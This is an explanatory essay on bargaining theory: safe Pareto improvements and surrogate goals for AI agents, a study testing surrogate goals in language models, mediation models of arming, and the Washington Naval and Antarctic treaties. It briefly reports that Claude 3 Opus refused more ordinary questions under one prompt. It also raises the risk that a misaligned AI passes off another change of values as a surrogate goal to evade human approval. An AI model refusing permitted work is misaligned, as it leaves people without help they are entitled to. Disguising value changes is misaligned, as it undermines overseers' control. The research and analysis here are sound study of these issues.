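The size of this guarantee depends on the dispute. If two sides can divide 100 units in any way, the worst efficient outcome for each is to get nothing. If war would destroy the prize and cost each side another 30, both would end up at −30, and the theorem would guarantee each at least 0 instead. If war would only destroy the prize, both would already end up at 0, so the theorem would add nothing. A side that gave in completely would get 0 only if the other side demanded all 100 units, so giving in to a more moderate demand might leave it with more than the theorem guarantees.

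The floor is low because a more generous fallback would give the other side a reason to refuse. Suppose the first person offered to settle any clash with a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth an average of 2 to each. A second person who would have accepted slot 1 and got 1 could then get 2 by refusing, which would leave the first person with 2 instead of 3. If the fallback is slot 3, refusing gives the second person 1, the same as giving in. Each side therefore offers only fallbacks that are no better for the other side than giving in completely, unless the other was already due to get more. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no stronger guarantee is available in general. A side that is confident the other will accept its favourite outcome has no reason to offer anything better than the floor.

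This fallback creates a different temptation, to insist on a favourite slot. Without the fallback, a person who insists gets 3 if the other gives way and 0 if not, while giving way guarantees 1. With slot 3 as the fallback, insisting yields 3 or 1, so it is never worse than giving way. If both people therefore always insist, they get 1 each in slot 3, although by default one of them might sometimes have given way, for a total of 4.

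### What the theorem assumes

The theorem avoids that problem by taking the default programs as given and assuming beliefs that rule out certain responses. Each side must be certain that the other won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate or for adding the modest fallback outcomes to its set. The Center on Long-Term Risk defends such beliefs by arguing that a side can offer the fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder against people who make such offers. An opponent who bargained harder would then lose the fallback that made doing so worthwhile.

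The agenda also reports two objections. First, a side may not look closely at the other's program, for fear that a detailed response would make it exploitable. It might instead react to a crude fact, such as whether the other renegotiates at all, and be more aggressive towards those who do. Second, in an objection the agenda credits to Lukas Finnveden, the published algorithm offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same general procedure, however aggressively that opponent renegotiates, so the opponent has little to lose by pushing harder. Making the offer conditional seems an easy fix, but the Center's researchers have not yet confirmed that the proof still works.

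The other assumptions are that the sides submit their programs at the same time, know each other's payoffs, and can read each other's code exactly. The last is especially demanding, because a side has to verify what the other program would have demanded in circumstances that never arose. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument survives if one side commits first, though the researchers want to check this. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention real commitments that have some of the necessary features, such as climate bills that take effect only if other countries pass matching ones. But such a bill would not show how high a government's demands would otherwise have been.

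### Whether the demand would have been the same

Even if a safe Pareto improvement doesn't alter the demands submitted to it, it can lead sides to submit higher ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A side that expects this effect will take part only if doing so doesn't raise the other side's demands. In its agenda, the Center gives two ways to make this condition precise and describes both as provisional.

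Participation independence means that a side makes the same demand it would have made if the other side had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. A side can meet one condition without meeting the other when it has to set its demand without knowing what the other side will do.

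The agenda's example is a party that demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that the counterpart would stay out. The party satisfies participation independence, because its demand doesn't respond to the counterpart's choice. It violates foreknowledge independence, because it raised its demand expecting an agreement to soften any clash. If the counterpart demands 50% and stays out, the demands add up to 110%, and the two have a real conflict with nothing to soften it. Had the party known, both would have demanded 50% and avoided the conflict.

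Under participation independence, a side makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart agrees, so agreeing does not weaken the counterpart's bargaining position. The condition holds in the 2024 theorem because the sides commit independently and the renegotiation programs keep their defaults. The argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear, and the Center's researchers have not settled whether counterparts would insist on it. Its main advantage is that an AI developer who met it would not make conflict more likely with those who refuse to take part.

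Either condition uses what a side would have demanded in a hypothetical world as a baseline. That demand can't be observed the way a date or a count of ships can, so each side has an incentive to claim that it would always have demanded a lot. To discourage arming, the conditions would also have to cover choices made before the bargaining. In the example with the weapon, the side would not have armed had it known that its rival would refuse to soften a clash. Its demand of 75 may be the same whether or not the rival takes part, even though it armed because of the improvement. Models of peace talks raise a similar problem. The agenda quotes Oesterheld making a similar point about a person who will hand their resources to an AI in 20 years. Because the person knows the AI will use surrogate goals, they make many decisions differently in the meantime.

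### Why the order of commitments may matter

Oesterheld also identified what he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for safe Pareto improvements, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes this gap. His proof with Conitzer compares an improvement only with having the representatives play the original game. A side that prefers the improvement to the original game might prefer some other option to both.

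The desert dispute shows how this could happen. Under the improvement, a clash between leaders is worth 1 to Aliceland. Its parliament could replace Alice with somebody who always demands the desert, and Aliceland would then get 2 if Bob refrains and 1 if he doesn't. Before the improvement, the same appointment risked a payoff of −3. With Alice in charge, the improvement is better for Aliceland than the original game, but the proof doesn't show that the parliament should keep her.

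One reply, which DiGiovanni and colleagues attempt, is to look for improvements that work from any starting strategy, so that no default has special status. If their assumptions about beliefs hold, a side does no worse by adding renegotiation to whatever program it prefers. But this doesn't settle which program the side will prefer once it knows renegotiation is available.

Oesterheld also suggests splitting the decision into stages, which he calls decision factorization. A side first adopts a surrogate goal and only afterwards decides whether to make other commitments. Whoever then chooses how to respond to threats already cares about the surrogate, so they have something to lose in a clash over it. If the demands came first, the people setting them would know that a clash would do them little harm, and they would have less reason for restraint. In the desert, the parliament itself, and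 not just the commission, would have to come to dread a clash between leaders before it chose whom to appoint. Such a change of goals is more realistic for an AI system than for a human parliament.

If surrogate goals have to be adopted before other bargaining commitments, a developer could lose the chance to use them without noticing. The agenda gives the example of a rule that forbids an AI from changing its values without human approval. The rule is sensible in most circumstances, but if a war between AI systems had killed the people who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans. That exception would need safeguards, since a misaligned AI could try to pass off some other change of values as a surrogate goal.

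Early commitments can also clash before any improvement is available. In another of the agenda's examples, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both might commit before either sees the other's commitment. Either could promise to withdraw its demand if the two were incompatible, but a rival that knew this would demand more, so each has a reason to make its commitment unconditional.

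The Center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out later improvements, or fail to suggest an improvement where one is clearly advisable. The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. The researchers also want to write a short case for AI companies to preserve the option of using safe Pareto improvements where they can do so with little sacrifice, and to measure which parts of the research AI systems can do reliably. They say that, anecdotally, current models reason poorly about the subject even when given a lot of background.

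### Tests of surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can respond to surrogate threats as they would to real ones. The surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as it would have spent on spreading the rumours.

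The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 such scenarios and corrected them by hand. For each one, they sampled a model's decision 20 times and compared how often it gave in to the real threat before the change and to the surrogate threat afterwards. Each scenario also included a pointless threat, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

They compared four methods. The first was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal and told the model to adopt it. The second was fine-tuning (further training on examples), which taught the model to answer surrogate threats with the responses it had given to real ones. The third split the task into three steps, each in a fresh conversation. The model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any surrogate threat as the real threat it stood for, and then responded to the rewritten message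 as usual. The fourth used the same three steps with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

If a model can tell that a threat is only a surrogate, it may be less likely to give in, because the threat won't harm its user. The theory has to address this problem too, and the three-step method handles it by showing the model only an ordinary threat in the last step.

Fine-tuning matched the models' original responses most closely, the three-step method came a close second, and the prompt did much worse. The researchers also checked whether the models had begun to care about burning money in general. They wrote 1,216 scenarios that contained no threat but let a model act to stop money from burning, and measured how much each method changed its decisions.

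| Method | Match with responses to real threats | Approximate change in decisions where there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with no reasoning before the answer | Much worse | Over 10% |
| Prompt, with reasoning before the answer | Much worse | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Closest | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The three-step method also had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The prompt, however, sharply reduced the scores of one model, Claude 3 Opus, apparently because the model refused more questions. On balance, Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method.

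The experiment has some weaknesses. GPT-3.5, the only model the researchers fine-tuned, often refused to rewrite threats, so it gave usable three-step results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. All the models were old by 2026. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote instructions to make the models' starting behaviour more varied and more sensible, and the results may depend on those instructions.

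The experiment also had no live threatener to choose how much to demand, whether to acquire the means to carry out a threat, or whether to believe in the surrogate goal. A threatener facing one of these models would have no reason to prefer the surrogate, because the model treats both kinds of threat alike. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the model slightly less willing to give in to real threats, but this could hurt its owner if a threatener ignored the surrogate. They propose that future tests measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would come closer to showing whether surrogate goals change the reward for making threats.

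## A mediator that holds down arming before a dispute begins

Like safe Pareto improvements, ordinary peace talks can encourage arming, because a side risks less by arming if war is less likely. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) found that direct talks can increase arming so much that war becomes more common overall. In the same model, a mediator reduces both arming and war, even though the mediator arrives after the sides have armed and tries only to settle the dispute at hand.

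### Arming in secret

The comparison of division rules assumed that each side knows how strong the other is. In this model, each of two sides first decides in secret whether to pay for arms. They then dispute a prize and may hold talks, directly or through a mediator. Finally, each side states a demand, as in the closing stage of Nash's model, except that the sides split anything left over equally. If the demands are incompatible, they fight, and the war destroys part of the prize.

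In this invented example, the prize is 100 units, war destroys 20 of them, and arming costs 6. An armed side beats an unarmed one 75% of the time, and the odds are even if both sides or neither are armed. War is therefore worth 60 to an armed side and 20 to an unarmed rival, or 40 to each if they are equally strong.

Without talks, in the best equilibrium for both sides, an armed side demands 60 and an unarmed side demands 40. Two unarmed sides demand 80 between them, split the remaining 20, and get 50 each. An armed side and an unarmed one settle on 60 and 40. Two armed sides demand 120 between them, so they fight and get 40 each.

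If its rival is unarmed, a side that arms gets 60 minus the 6 it spent, which is 4 more than the 50 it would have had. If its rival is armed, it gets 34 instead of 40, a loss of 6. Neither side can be sure to stay unarmed, because the other would then arm in secret. Nor can both be sure to arm and then settle peacefully, because each would secretly save the cost. Each side therefore arms some of the time, just often enough that arming and not arming are equally good:

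chance of arming = gain against an unarmed rival / (that gain + loss against an armed rival).

In this example, each side arms with probability 4/(4 + 6), or 40%. War happens when both are armed, which is 16% of the time. The 40% could be the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds, so the sides do not have to choose at random.

### Why direct talks lead to more war

Now suppose the two sides meet after deciding whether to arm, and each says whether it is armed. Neither can check the other's claim. Two sides that know they are both armed would rather take 50 each than fight for 40 each. But if talks always succeeded when both sides claimed to be armed, an unarmed side could safely claim to be armed and hope for 60. These talks must therefore fail often enough to discourage bluffing. When each side arms 40% of the time, at most one in six of them can succeed.

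Suppose one in ten succeeds. If the sides armed as often as before, the chance of war would fall from 16% to 14.4%. But a side that arms and meets an armed rival now gets 41 on average before its costs, so its loss from arming is 5 instead of 6. Each side's chance of arming rises to 4/(4 + 5), or 44.4%, and the chance of war rises to 17.8%.

The increase occurs because the risk of fighting another armed side is what deters a side from arming. Without talks, an armed side in the example has a 40% chance of war. Talks reduce that risk for a given amount of arming, so both sides arm more often until it is back to 40%. Each armed side is then as likely to fight as before, but more sides are armed. Meirowitz and colleagues proved that, under their conditions on costs, any direct talks that make peace more likely for given strengths increase both arming and war once the sides can adjust how much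 they arm. In a draft with the same title, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013) reported that if direct talks settle as many disputes as they can, the sides do no better than if they always armed and fought.

### What the mediator is told and what it proposes

The mediator in the model has no spies, money or troops. It asks each side in private whether it is armed, then brings them together and either proposes a division or quits. At Camp David, Jimmy Carter similarly carried messages back and forth before making a final proposal. The model's design comes from the economist Roger Myerson, who showed that a mediator loses nothing by using a procedure in which each side does best by reporting truthfully.

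Meirowitz and colleagues' formulas give these rules for the example.

| What the sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both unarmed | Proposes 50 each |
| One armed | Proposes 60 for the armed side and 40 for the other nine times in ten, and otherwise 50 each |
| Both armed | Proposes 50 each 17.5% of the time, and otherwise quits, so they fight |

An armed side that receives a proposal of 50 cannot tell whether its rival is armed. In the example the two possibilities are equally likely, and a war would be worth 40 against an armed rival and 60 against an unarmed one. The average is 50, the same as the proposal, so the side accepts. It would have refused if it had known that its rival was unarmed.

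Direct talks lack this confidentiality. An unarmed side facing an armed rival gets 40 if it admits its weakness directly, but 41 on average if it admits it to the mediator. Because honesty brings a better settlement, the mediator needs fewer wars to discourage bluffing. An unarmed side that falsely claimed to be armed would get 59 on average from an unarmed rival, but an armed rival would usually fight it, and it would get only 20 from that war. Overall, it would average 46.7, the same as if it told the truth.

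The mediator also makes arming less attractive. Against an unarmed rival, an armed side now gets 59 on average instead of 60, so it gains 3 by arming instead of 4. Against an armed rival it loses 5.25.

| | Gain from arming if the rival is unarmed | Loss from arming if the rival is armed | Chance that each side arms | Chance of war | Average payoff to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 4 | 6 | 40% | 16% | 46.0 |
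| Direct talks that settle one in ten disputes between armed sides | 4 | 5 | 44.4% | 17.8% | 45.6 |
| Mediator | 3 | 5.25 | 36.4% | 10.9% | 46.7 |

The mediator discourages arming as a side effect of getting truthful reports. It keeps the reward for pretending to be armed as low as possible, which also minimises the reward for actually being armed. Some reward remains because an armed side still usually gets 60 from an unarmed one. In the example, the mediator prevents about a third of the wars but reduces arming by only about a tenth.

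### Why enforcement would not help

*Mediation and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues 2012), an earlier draft of the 2019 article, lists three common reasons for thinking that mediators are weak: they know only what the sides tell them, they cannot enforce their proposals, and nobody asks them to prevent arming. The 2019 article shows that the last two do not matter in this model. An arbitrator who could enforce rulings would produce the same amount of arming and the same chance of war as a mediator. So would an institution that aimed to discourage arming, as long as it had no information or money of its own.

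The participation limit explains this, since the mediator already holds an armed side to exactly what it expects from war.

### The conditions on costs and on quitting

The main results depend on G, the amount an armed side gains by fighting an unarmed rival instead of splitting the prize equally, and L, the amount it loses by fighting an armed rival instead of splitting equally. The main text's proof about direct talks covers cases in which the ratio γ = G/L is at least 1, so that war is not too destructive and arms give a large advantage. It also requires the cost of arming to lie between Gγ/(γ + 1) and G(γ + 1)/(γ + 2).

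In the example, G and L are both 10, so the cost of arming must be between 5 and about 6.7. That is a narrow range, although the appendices cover other cases. If arming cost more than 10, neither side would arm.

Meirowitz and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a mediator of this type adds nothing if each side's secret concerns only itself, such as how much it would suffer in a war. The mediator is useful here because an armed side's decision to fight depends on its rival's strength, which the mediator can keep hidden.

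The mediator must also be able to commit to quitting. When both sides report that they are armed, it usually has to quit and let them fight, even though both would prefer to settle for 50 each. A mediator who cares about peace will be tempted to try again, and if the sides expect that, unarmed ones will claim to be armed. The researchers interviewed Gianluca Esposito, a Council of Europe official who had worked on mediations connected with the Bosnian war. He confirmed that mediators understand the importance of a credible threat to quit.

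Some failures of commitment do no harm, because mediators who can quit can do so more often to compensate. In the example, the result holds if the chance that the sides reopen talks on their own plus the chance that the mediator cannot quit is at most 17.5%. That limit is strict for real wars, in which governments often return to negotiations after talks collapse.

### Whether the sides would choose the mediator

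Before arming, both sides would choose the mediator, since each expects 46.7 with it, compared with 46 without talks and 45.6 with the direct talks in the table. A side that has already armed has less reason to agree to mediation. At the mediator's rate of arming, it expects 52.7 from the mediator before subtracting its costs, and direct talks could give it up to 0.3 more. An unarmed side would still prefer the mediator.

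The model assumes that both sides go to the mediator and accept its procedure, so it does not show whether an armed side would agree to mediation if it had a choice. Refusing might also reveal that side's strength. The safest time to get consent is therefore before anyone has armed, as with the equal sacrifice rule, and a treaty could commit the parties to mediation in any later dispute. Governments sometimes hand over control of the procedure. The researchers count more than 30 territorial disputes that went to international adjudication after the First World War.

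This design has no baseline date or stock for the sides to compete over. But the mediator has to know how destructive a war would be, how much arming improves a side's chances of winning, and how often sides arm. If it misjudges these, it may offer an armed side too little to prevent a war or quit too rarely to discourage bluffing.

### When outsiders change the war itself

In *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (2019, published in a journal in 2022), Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues asked what happens when outsiders are expected to send aid, weapons or inspectors. In their model, only one side, the challenger, can arm in secret. Its opponent, the leader, then makes a single offer, and war follows if the challenger refuses.

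In another invented example, a government and a rebel group dispute 100 units. Arming costs the rebels 6 units. If they arm, they have a 40% chance of winning a war that leaves 70 units. If they don't, they have a 20% chance of winning a war that leaves 80. War is therefore worth 28 units to armed rebels and 16 to unarmed ones.

The government can offer 28, which the rebels will accept whether or not they are armed, and keep 72. Or it can offer 16 and keep 84, but armed rebels will refuse, and the resulting war would be worth only 42 to the government. The government does equally well with either offer when the rebels are armed 28.6% of the time. Rebels who arm get 22 after their costs, which is also what unarmed rebels get on average if the government makes the low offer half the time. War happens only when armed rebels receive the low offer, so the chance of war is half of 28.6%, or 14.3%.

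| What outsiders do | Chance that the rebels arm | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Send aid that saves 10 more units in any war | 41.2% | 17.6% |
| Raise the cost of arming from 6 to 9 | 28.6% | 21.4% |
| Raise armed rebels' chance of winning from 40% to 45% | 34.1% | 13.2% |
| Send inspectors who reveal whether the rebels are armed one time in four | 28.6% | 7.1% |

Humanitarian aid makes war more likely because it makes war less costly for both sides. Help that is useful only to well-armed rebels makes them arm more often, but it also makes the government more generous, and peace becomes slightly more likely. When arms cost more, the government makes the low offer more often, and the rebels arm as often as before. The rebels stop arming only when the cost passes 12, and then there is no war.

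Inspections halve the chance of war here without reducing arming, and the government gets the whole benefit. If inspections always succeeded, there would be no war, but the rebels would always arm, because spending 6 would raise the offer they receive from 16 to 28. Making arms visible can therefore prevent war without removing the reward for arming.

Making arms more expensive has different effects in the two models. In the mediation example without talks, raising the cost from 6 to 6.5 reduces the chance of arming from 40% to 35% and the chance of war from 16% to about 12%. In the intervention model, a higher cost leads to more war until arming stops altogether. An arms embargo could therefore help or hurt, depending on whether both sides can arm and who makes the offers. Meirowitz and colleagues showed that the sides' average payoffs are the same when the challenger can choose any level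 of arms up to a maximum. For the chance of war, they relied on a special case and simulations, without a general proof.

### Evidence from real disputes

Meirowitz and colleagues' 2013 draft includes a simple comparison of government army sizes in civil wars between 1989 and 2003. The armies averaged 273,901 troops where the two sides negotiated directly and 124,277 where they used a mediator. The difference is statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence because large states have large armies for many reasons and may also be better able to refuse a mediator. The published article leaves the comparison out.

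*Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2011) combines a model with a statistical analysis of conflicts. It found that mediation aimed at providing missing information was highly effective and did better than other kinds of outside intervention, including coercion. That supports the idea that a mediator without troops can be useful. However, the mediators in its model succeed by providing information about what each side would accept, whereas Myerson's mediator succeeds partly by withholding it. Comparing disputes that have already begun also cannot show whether the prospect of mediation discouraged arming. That would require data on how heavily states armed when they expected a mediator, including states that never entered a dispute.

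## The Washington Naval Treaty: shares fixed by the fleets of 1921

The naval powers that met in Washington in November 1921 tried to stop the arms buildup itself, whereas a mediator leaves both sides free to arm and tries to settle the dispute that follows. They used their existing fleets as a baseline that later building could not change, and spent much of the next month arguing about how to count those fleets.

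### The American proposal

After the First World War, the United States, the British Empire and Japan all had programmes to build more capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). President Warren Harding opened the Washington Conference with a general appeal for less armament. His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, then stunned the delegates with a detailed plan, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

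Under the plan in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), Britain, the United States and Japan would stop building capital ships, scrap many of those they had, and start no new ones for ten years. After that they could replace old ships, but only up to a fixed total tonnage for each country. The Spectator (1921) reported the totals as 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3.

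The United States offered to scrap 15 unfinished ships, on which it had already spent more than $330 million, and 15 old ones, about 846,000 tons in all. Britain would give up about 583,000 tons and Japan about 449,000.

Hughes argued that any nation was as free to compete as another, so each new programme would provoke a rival one. He based the shares on "existing naval strength", which he measured by the tonnage of capital ships, counting the work already done on unfinished ships.

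### How to count an unfinished ship

The American method counted a half-built ship at half its tonnage, according to a November 1921 newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Japan's naval experts wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. Officers from the three navies met to check the calculations. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921) records that Hughes told the French ambassador the officers had no important disagreement about the figures, only about whether to count ships under construction.

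According to the tonnages in the American plan, Japan had about 68% as much as the United States if only finished ships count, including the disputed battleship Mutsu, and about 56% if every unfinished ship counts as complete. Japan's demand was therefore close to the ratio for finished ships, and the American figure of 60% fell between the two percentages.

Counting unfinished ships and leaving them out can both be defended. Counting them rewards whoever has started the most, and the United States had 618,000 tons under construction. But those ships would soon have been finished if the talks had failed, so leaving them out would have understated American strength. A New Zealand newspaper in the Papers Past archive cited a forecast that by 1924 the United States would have 18 capital ships designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916, while Britain would have only one, the Hood. Britain had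 the largest finished fleet in 1921, but Hughes's plan gave it the same long-term total as the United States.

Hughes did not apply the existing-strength rule to France and Italy, because the war had disrupted their building. The French delegates worried that the three main powers would settle, before France's turn came, on a principle that hurt it. The treaty gave France and Italy 175,000 tons each, although France kept a larger fleet than Italy.

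### The Mutsu and the ships built to match it

The American plan listed the Mutsu as launched but unfinished, so Japan would have to scrap it. Japanese newspapers replied that the ship was already in commission.

Fifteen years later, American officials reviewed the minutes of the negotiations at a meeting recorded in Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*. In early December 1921, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's chief delegate, had told Hughes and the British delegate Arthur Balfour that the Mutsu had been practically complete for months, had steamed 500 miles under its own power, and had entered commission two days earlier. By his account, Japan commissioned the ship more than two weeks after Hughes announced the plan. Kato said the Japanese public would find it very hard to accept scrapping it.

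Hughes let Japan keep the Mutsu and scrap an older ship, the Settsu, instead. This would leave Japan with two modern battleships, which Hughes said mattered more than the small difference in tonnage. The three powers therefore also counted ships designed since Jutland as a second measure of strength. The United States could finish two more, the Colorado and the West Virginia, and scrap two old ones. Britain, whose only such ship was the Hood, could build two new ones and then scrap four old ones.

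The table uses tonnages from the American plan and the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), published in Foreign Relations of the United States. The two documents use different tonnage measures for British ships, so the British figures are only roughly comparable.

| Capital ships, in tons | Fleet in the American plan | Fleet after the Mutsu deal | Limit once replacement began |
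|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,850 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 604,450 | 558,950 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 299,700 | 301,320 | 315,000 |
| Japan as a share of the United States | 60% | 57% | 60% |

Japan kept its ship, but its fleet fell slightly as a share of the American one. The dispute also left the three fleets with five modern battleships that the original plan would have excluded. According to the Press Association's *Smaller Navies*, Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, thought the new terms were better for Britain than the old ones. He added that building the two ships would ease unemployment in the shipyards.

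### Why Japan accepted 60%

Japan was the weakest of the three powers and would probably have done worse without a treaty. The United States could afford to outbuild both its rivals, and StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, a popular history, argues that Japan would have run out of money first. Kato overruled his naval officers' protests by pointing to Japan's finances and its relations with the United States, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The American plan's figures show that Japan would have fallen below the 60% it was offered if every ship under construction had been finished, so the offer met the participation limit with some margin.

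Kato also wanted something he could show the public in return. He asked the United States not to strengthen its fortifications or naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and offered to leave several Japanese islands unfortified. Hughes first suggested that either country could fortify its islands, but that the other could then end the whole naval agreement. He later accepted a freeze on condition that Japan accept the rest of the settlement, including a separate pact on the Pacific among the United States, Britain, France and Japan.

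Article XIX of the treaty froze fortifications and bases in the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong, Formosa and other islands, but exempted Hawaii. Warships need bases for fuel and repairs, so the freeze made it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan. A Japanese fleet with 60% of the American tonnage was therefore safer in its own waters than the ratio suggests.

The United States probably gave up little by accepting the freeze. At the 1936 meeting, Admiral William Standley pointed out that the country had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and an army general called the islands indefensible. But some Americans thought Japan had won far more than it conceded. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an article reprinted by Teaching American History, dismissed the quarrel over 60% or 70% as "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective.

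Hughes also knew roughly how far Japan would go, because American code-breakers led by Herbert Yardley were reading Japanese diplomatic telegrams. Yardley later published an instruction of 28 November in which Tokyo told Kato to try for 65% and, if he had to, accept 60% in return for a freeze on Pacific defences. Having read it, Hughes could hold out for 60% without much fear that Japan would leave.

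The code-breaking may not have decided the outcome, because Japanese officials were giving similar signals openly. Kato was already asking Hughes and Balfour how he could justify 60% at home. Warren, the American ambassador, reported in a December 1921 telegram, *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*, that the Japanese foreign minister was willing to yield on the ratio as part of a wider settlement. Members of the emperor's advisory council understood that Japan would not insist on 70%. The foreign minister had told them that Britain, the United States and France would stand together and that Japan must not be isolated.

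### The contest moves to cruisers

Hughes had also proposed tonnage limits for smaller warships, again in the ratio 5:5:3. His plan would have limited the United States and Britain each to 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined and 90,000 tons of submarines, and Japan to 270,000 tons and 54,000 tons.

Britain wanted to abolish submarines. When the other powers refused, the British delegation would not accept any limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers and other ships it might need to hunt submarines, according to the New Zealand delegate's report in the National Library of New Zealand. The treaty therefore set no limit on how many cruisers a navy could have, though it limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

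Admirals now had a reason to build each cruiser up to the treaty limit. By 1930, Britain had built or was building 15 cruisers with 8-inch guns and Japan 12. The United States had started eight when Congress authorised 15 more in 1929. Graffagna's *Images in Perspective*, a student thesis on Japanese views of the conference, describes the capital-ship race as shifting to cruisers. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruiser totals, largely because Britain wanted many cruisers to protect its trade routes and the United States wanted parity.

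The treaty also left room to build aircraft carriers. Hughes had proposed 80,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, but the final limits were 135,000 tons each for those two and 81,000 for Japan. The powers could convert into carriers some of the capital ships they would otherwise have scrapped. Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga, both on Hughes's list of ships to scrap, and used them in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

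### The London treaty

In London in 1930, the three powers agreed to build no replacement capital ships until the end of 1936 (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, text published by NavWeaps). They also finally set totals for smaller warships.

| Limits in tons, 1930 | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
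| Cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Overall, Japan received just under 70% of the American total, close to the share it had wanted for capital ships in 1921.

The cruisers that the powers had built since 1922 affected the new limits. Japan's limit of 108,400 tons for large cruisers equaled the official tonnage of the 12 it had built or was building. Britain's limit also matched its 15 ships. The United States had built fewer, but the others accepted that it would build 18. A country that expects the next baseline to follow existing stocks has a reason to build before the next conference. The Washington treaty had provided for a conference eight years after it took effect. The incentive is stronger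 if a baseline is measured over a future period.

The London treaty opened another gap by exempting most warships under 600 tons. Japan designed torpedo boats to fit just below that size and armed them heavily. One of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in 1934 because it was top-heavy.

### Japan leaves

The Washington treaty was to run until the end of 1936, and would end then for all parties if any one of them gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934.

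Japan then took part in a final conference in London, from December 1935 to March 1936, but left after a few weeks. According to an official American account reproduced by ibiblio, Japan wanted a "common upper limit", the same total for all three navies. The Americans replied that the three had different needs and were not equally vulnerable, so equal navies would not give them equal security. In 1937 Japan began the battleship Yamato, nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

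The exit rule helped hold the treaty together only while Japan expected to do badly in an unrestricted building race. A country that left would lose its guaranteed share, because its rivals would also be free to build more. By 1934, Japanese leaders were willing to accept that risk.

### Did the ratio remove the reward for building?

While it lasted, the Washington Naval Treaty largely removed the reward for building capital ships, because an extra battleship could no longer improve a country's share. Apart from the two new British ships agreed in 1921, none of the three main powers began building a capital ship between the signing of the treaty and its expiry.

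The ratio also preserved part of the reward for having built earlier. The United States scrapped most of its unfinished ships but kept the negotiating advantage they had given it. The ratio also took account of what each country could afford to build next. A simple freeze of the 1921 fleets would have given Britain the largest share, and Japan more than 60% of the American total. A designer who copies the treaty's method should therefore expect countries to argue about their future capacity as well as their present stocks.

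Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, describes the conflicting lessons historians have drawn from the conference. Andrade (1966), in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, concluded that the naval treaties generally improved American security, but also argued that the deeper the antagonism between nations, the less likely they are to succeed at disarmament. At the 1936 meeting, the American diplomat Norman Davis said the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific in return for a pledge of political stability, and had got extreme instability instead.

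Davis's complaint is fair about the 1930s, when Japan had invaded Manchuria and the wider settlement was collapsing. It is weaker as a criticism of the ratio, because the treaty let the United States build up to its limits in smaller ships, but Congress was slow to pay for them. The treaty's clearest failure to remove the reward for arming was the lack of a total for cruisers, an omission the powers took eight years to correct.

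## The Antarctic Treaty and the refusal to recognise conquest

The Washington Naval Treaty based each power's share on its existing fleet, which gave the powers a reason to argue about how to count the fleets. The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed on 1 December 1959, assigns no shares. It leaves open who owns the continent, but while it is in force nothing a country does there can improve its claim. Under a similar rule in international law, a state that takes land by force gains no title to it. All the Antarctic rivals signed the treaty, but governments apply the rule on conquest even to states that reject it.

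### Stations as evidence of a claim

Under the traditional law of territory, a country could acquire land that belonged to nobody by occupying and governing it. In Antarctica, a hut with a flag and a post office could therefore serve as evidence in a later dispute. Building a station for that purpose was close to arming, because it improved a country's position by weakening its rivals'.

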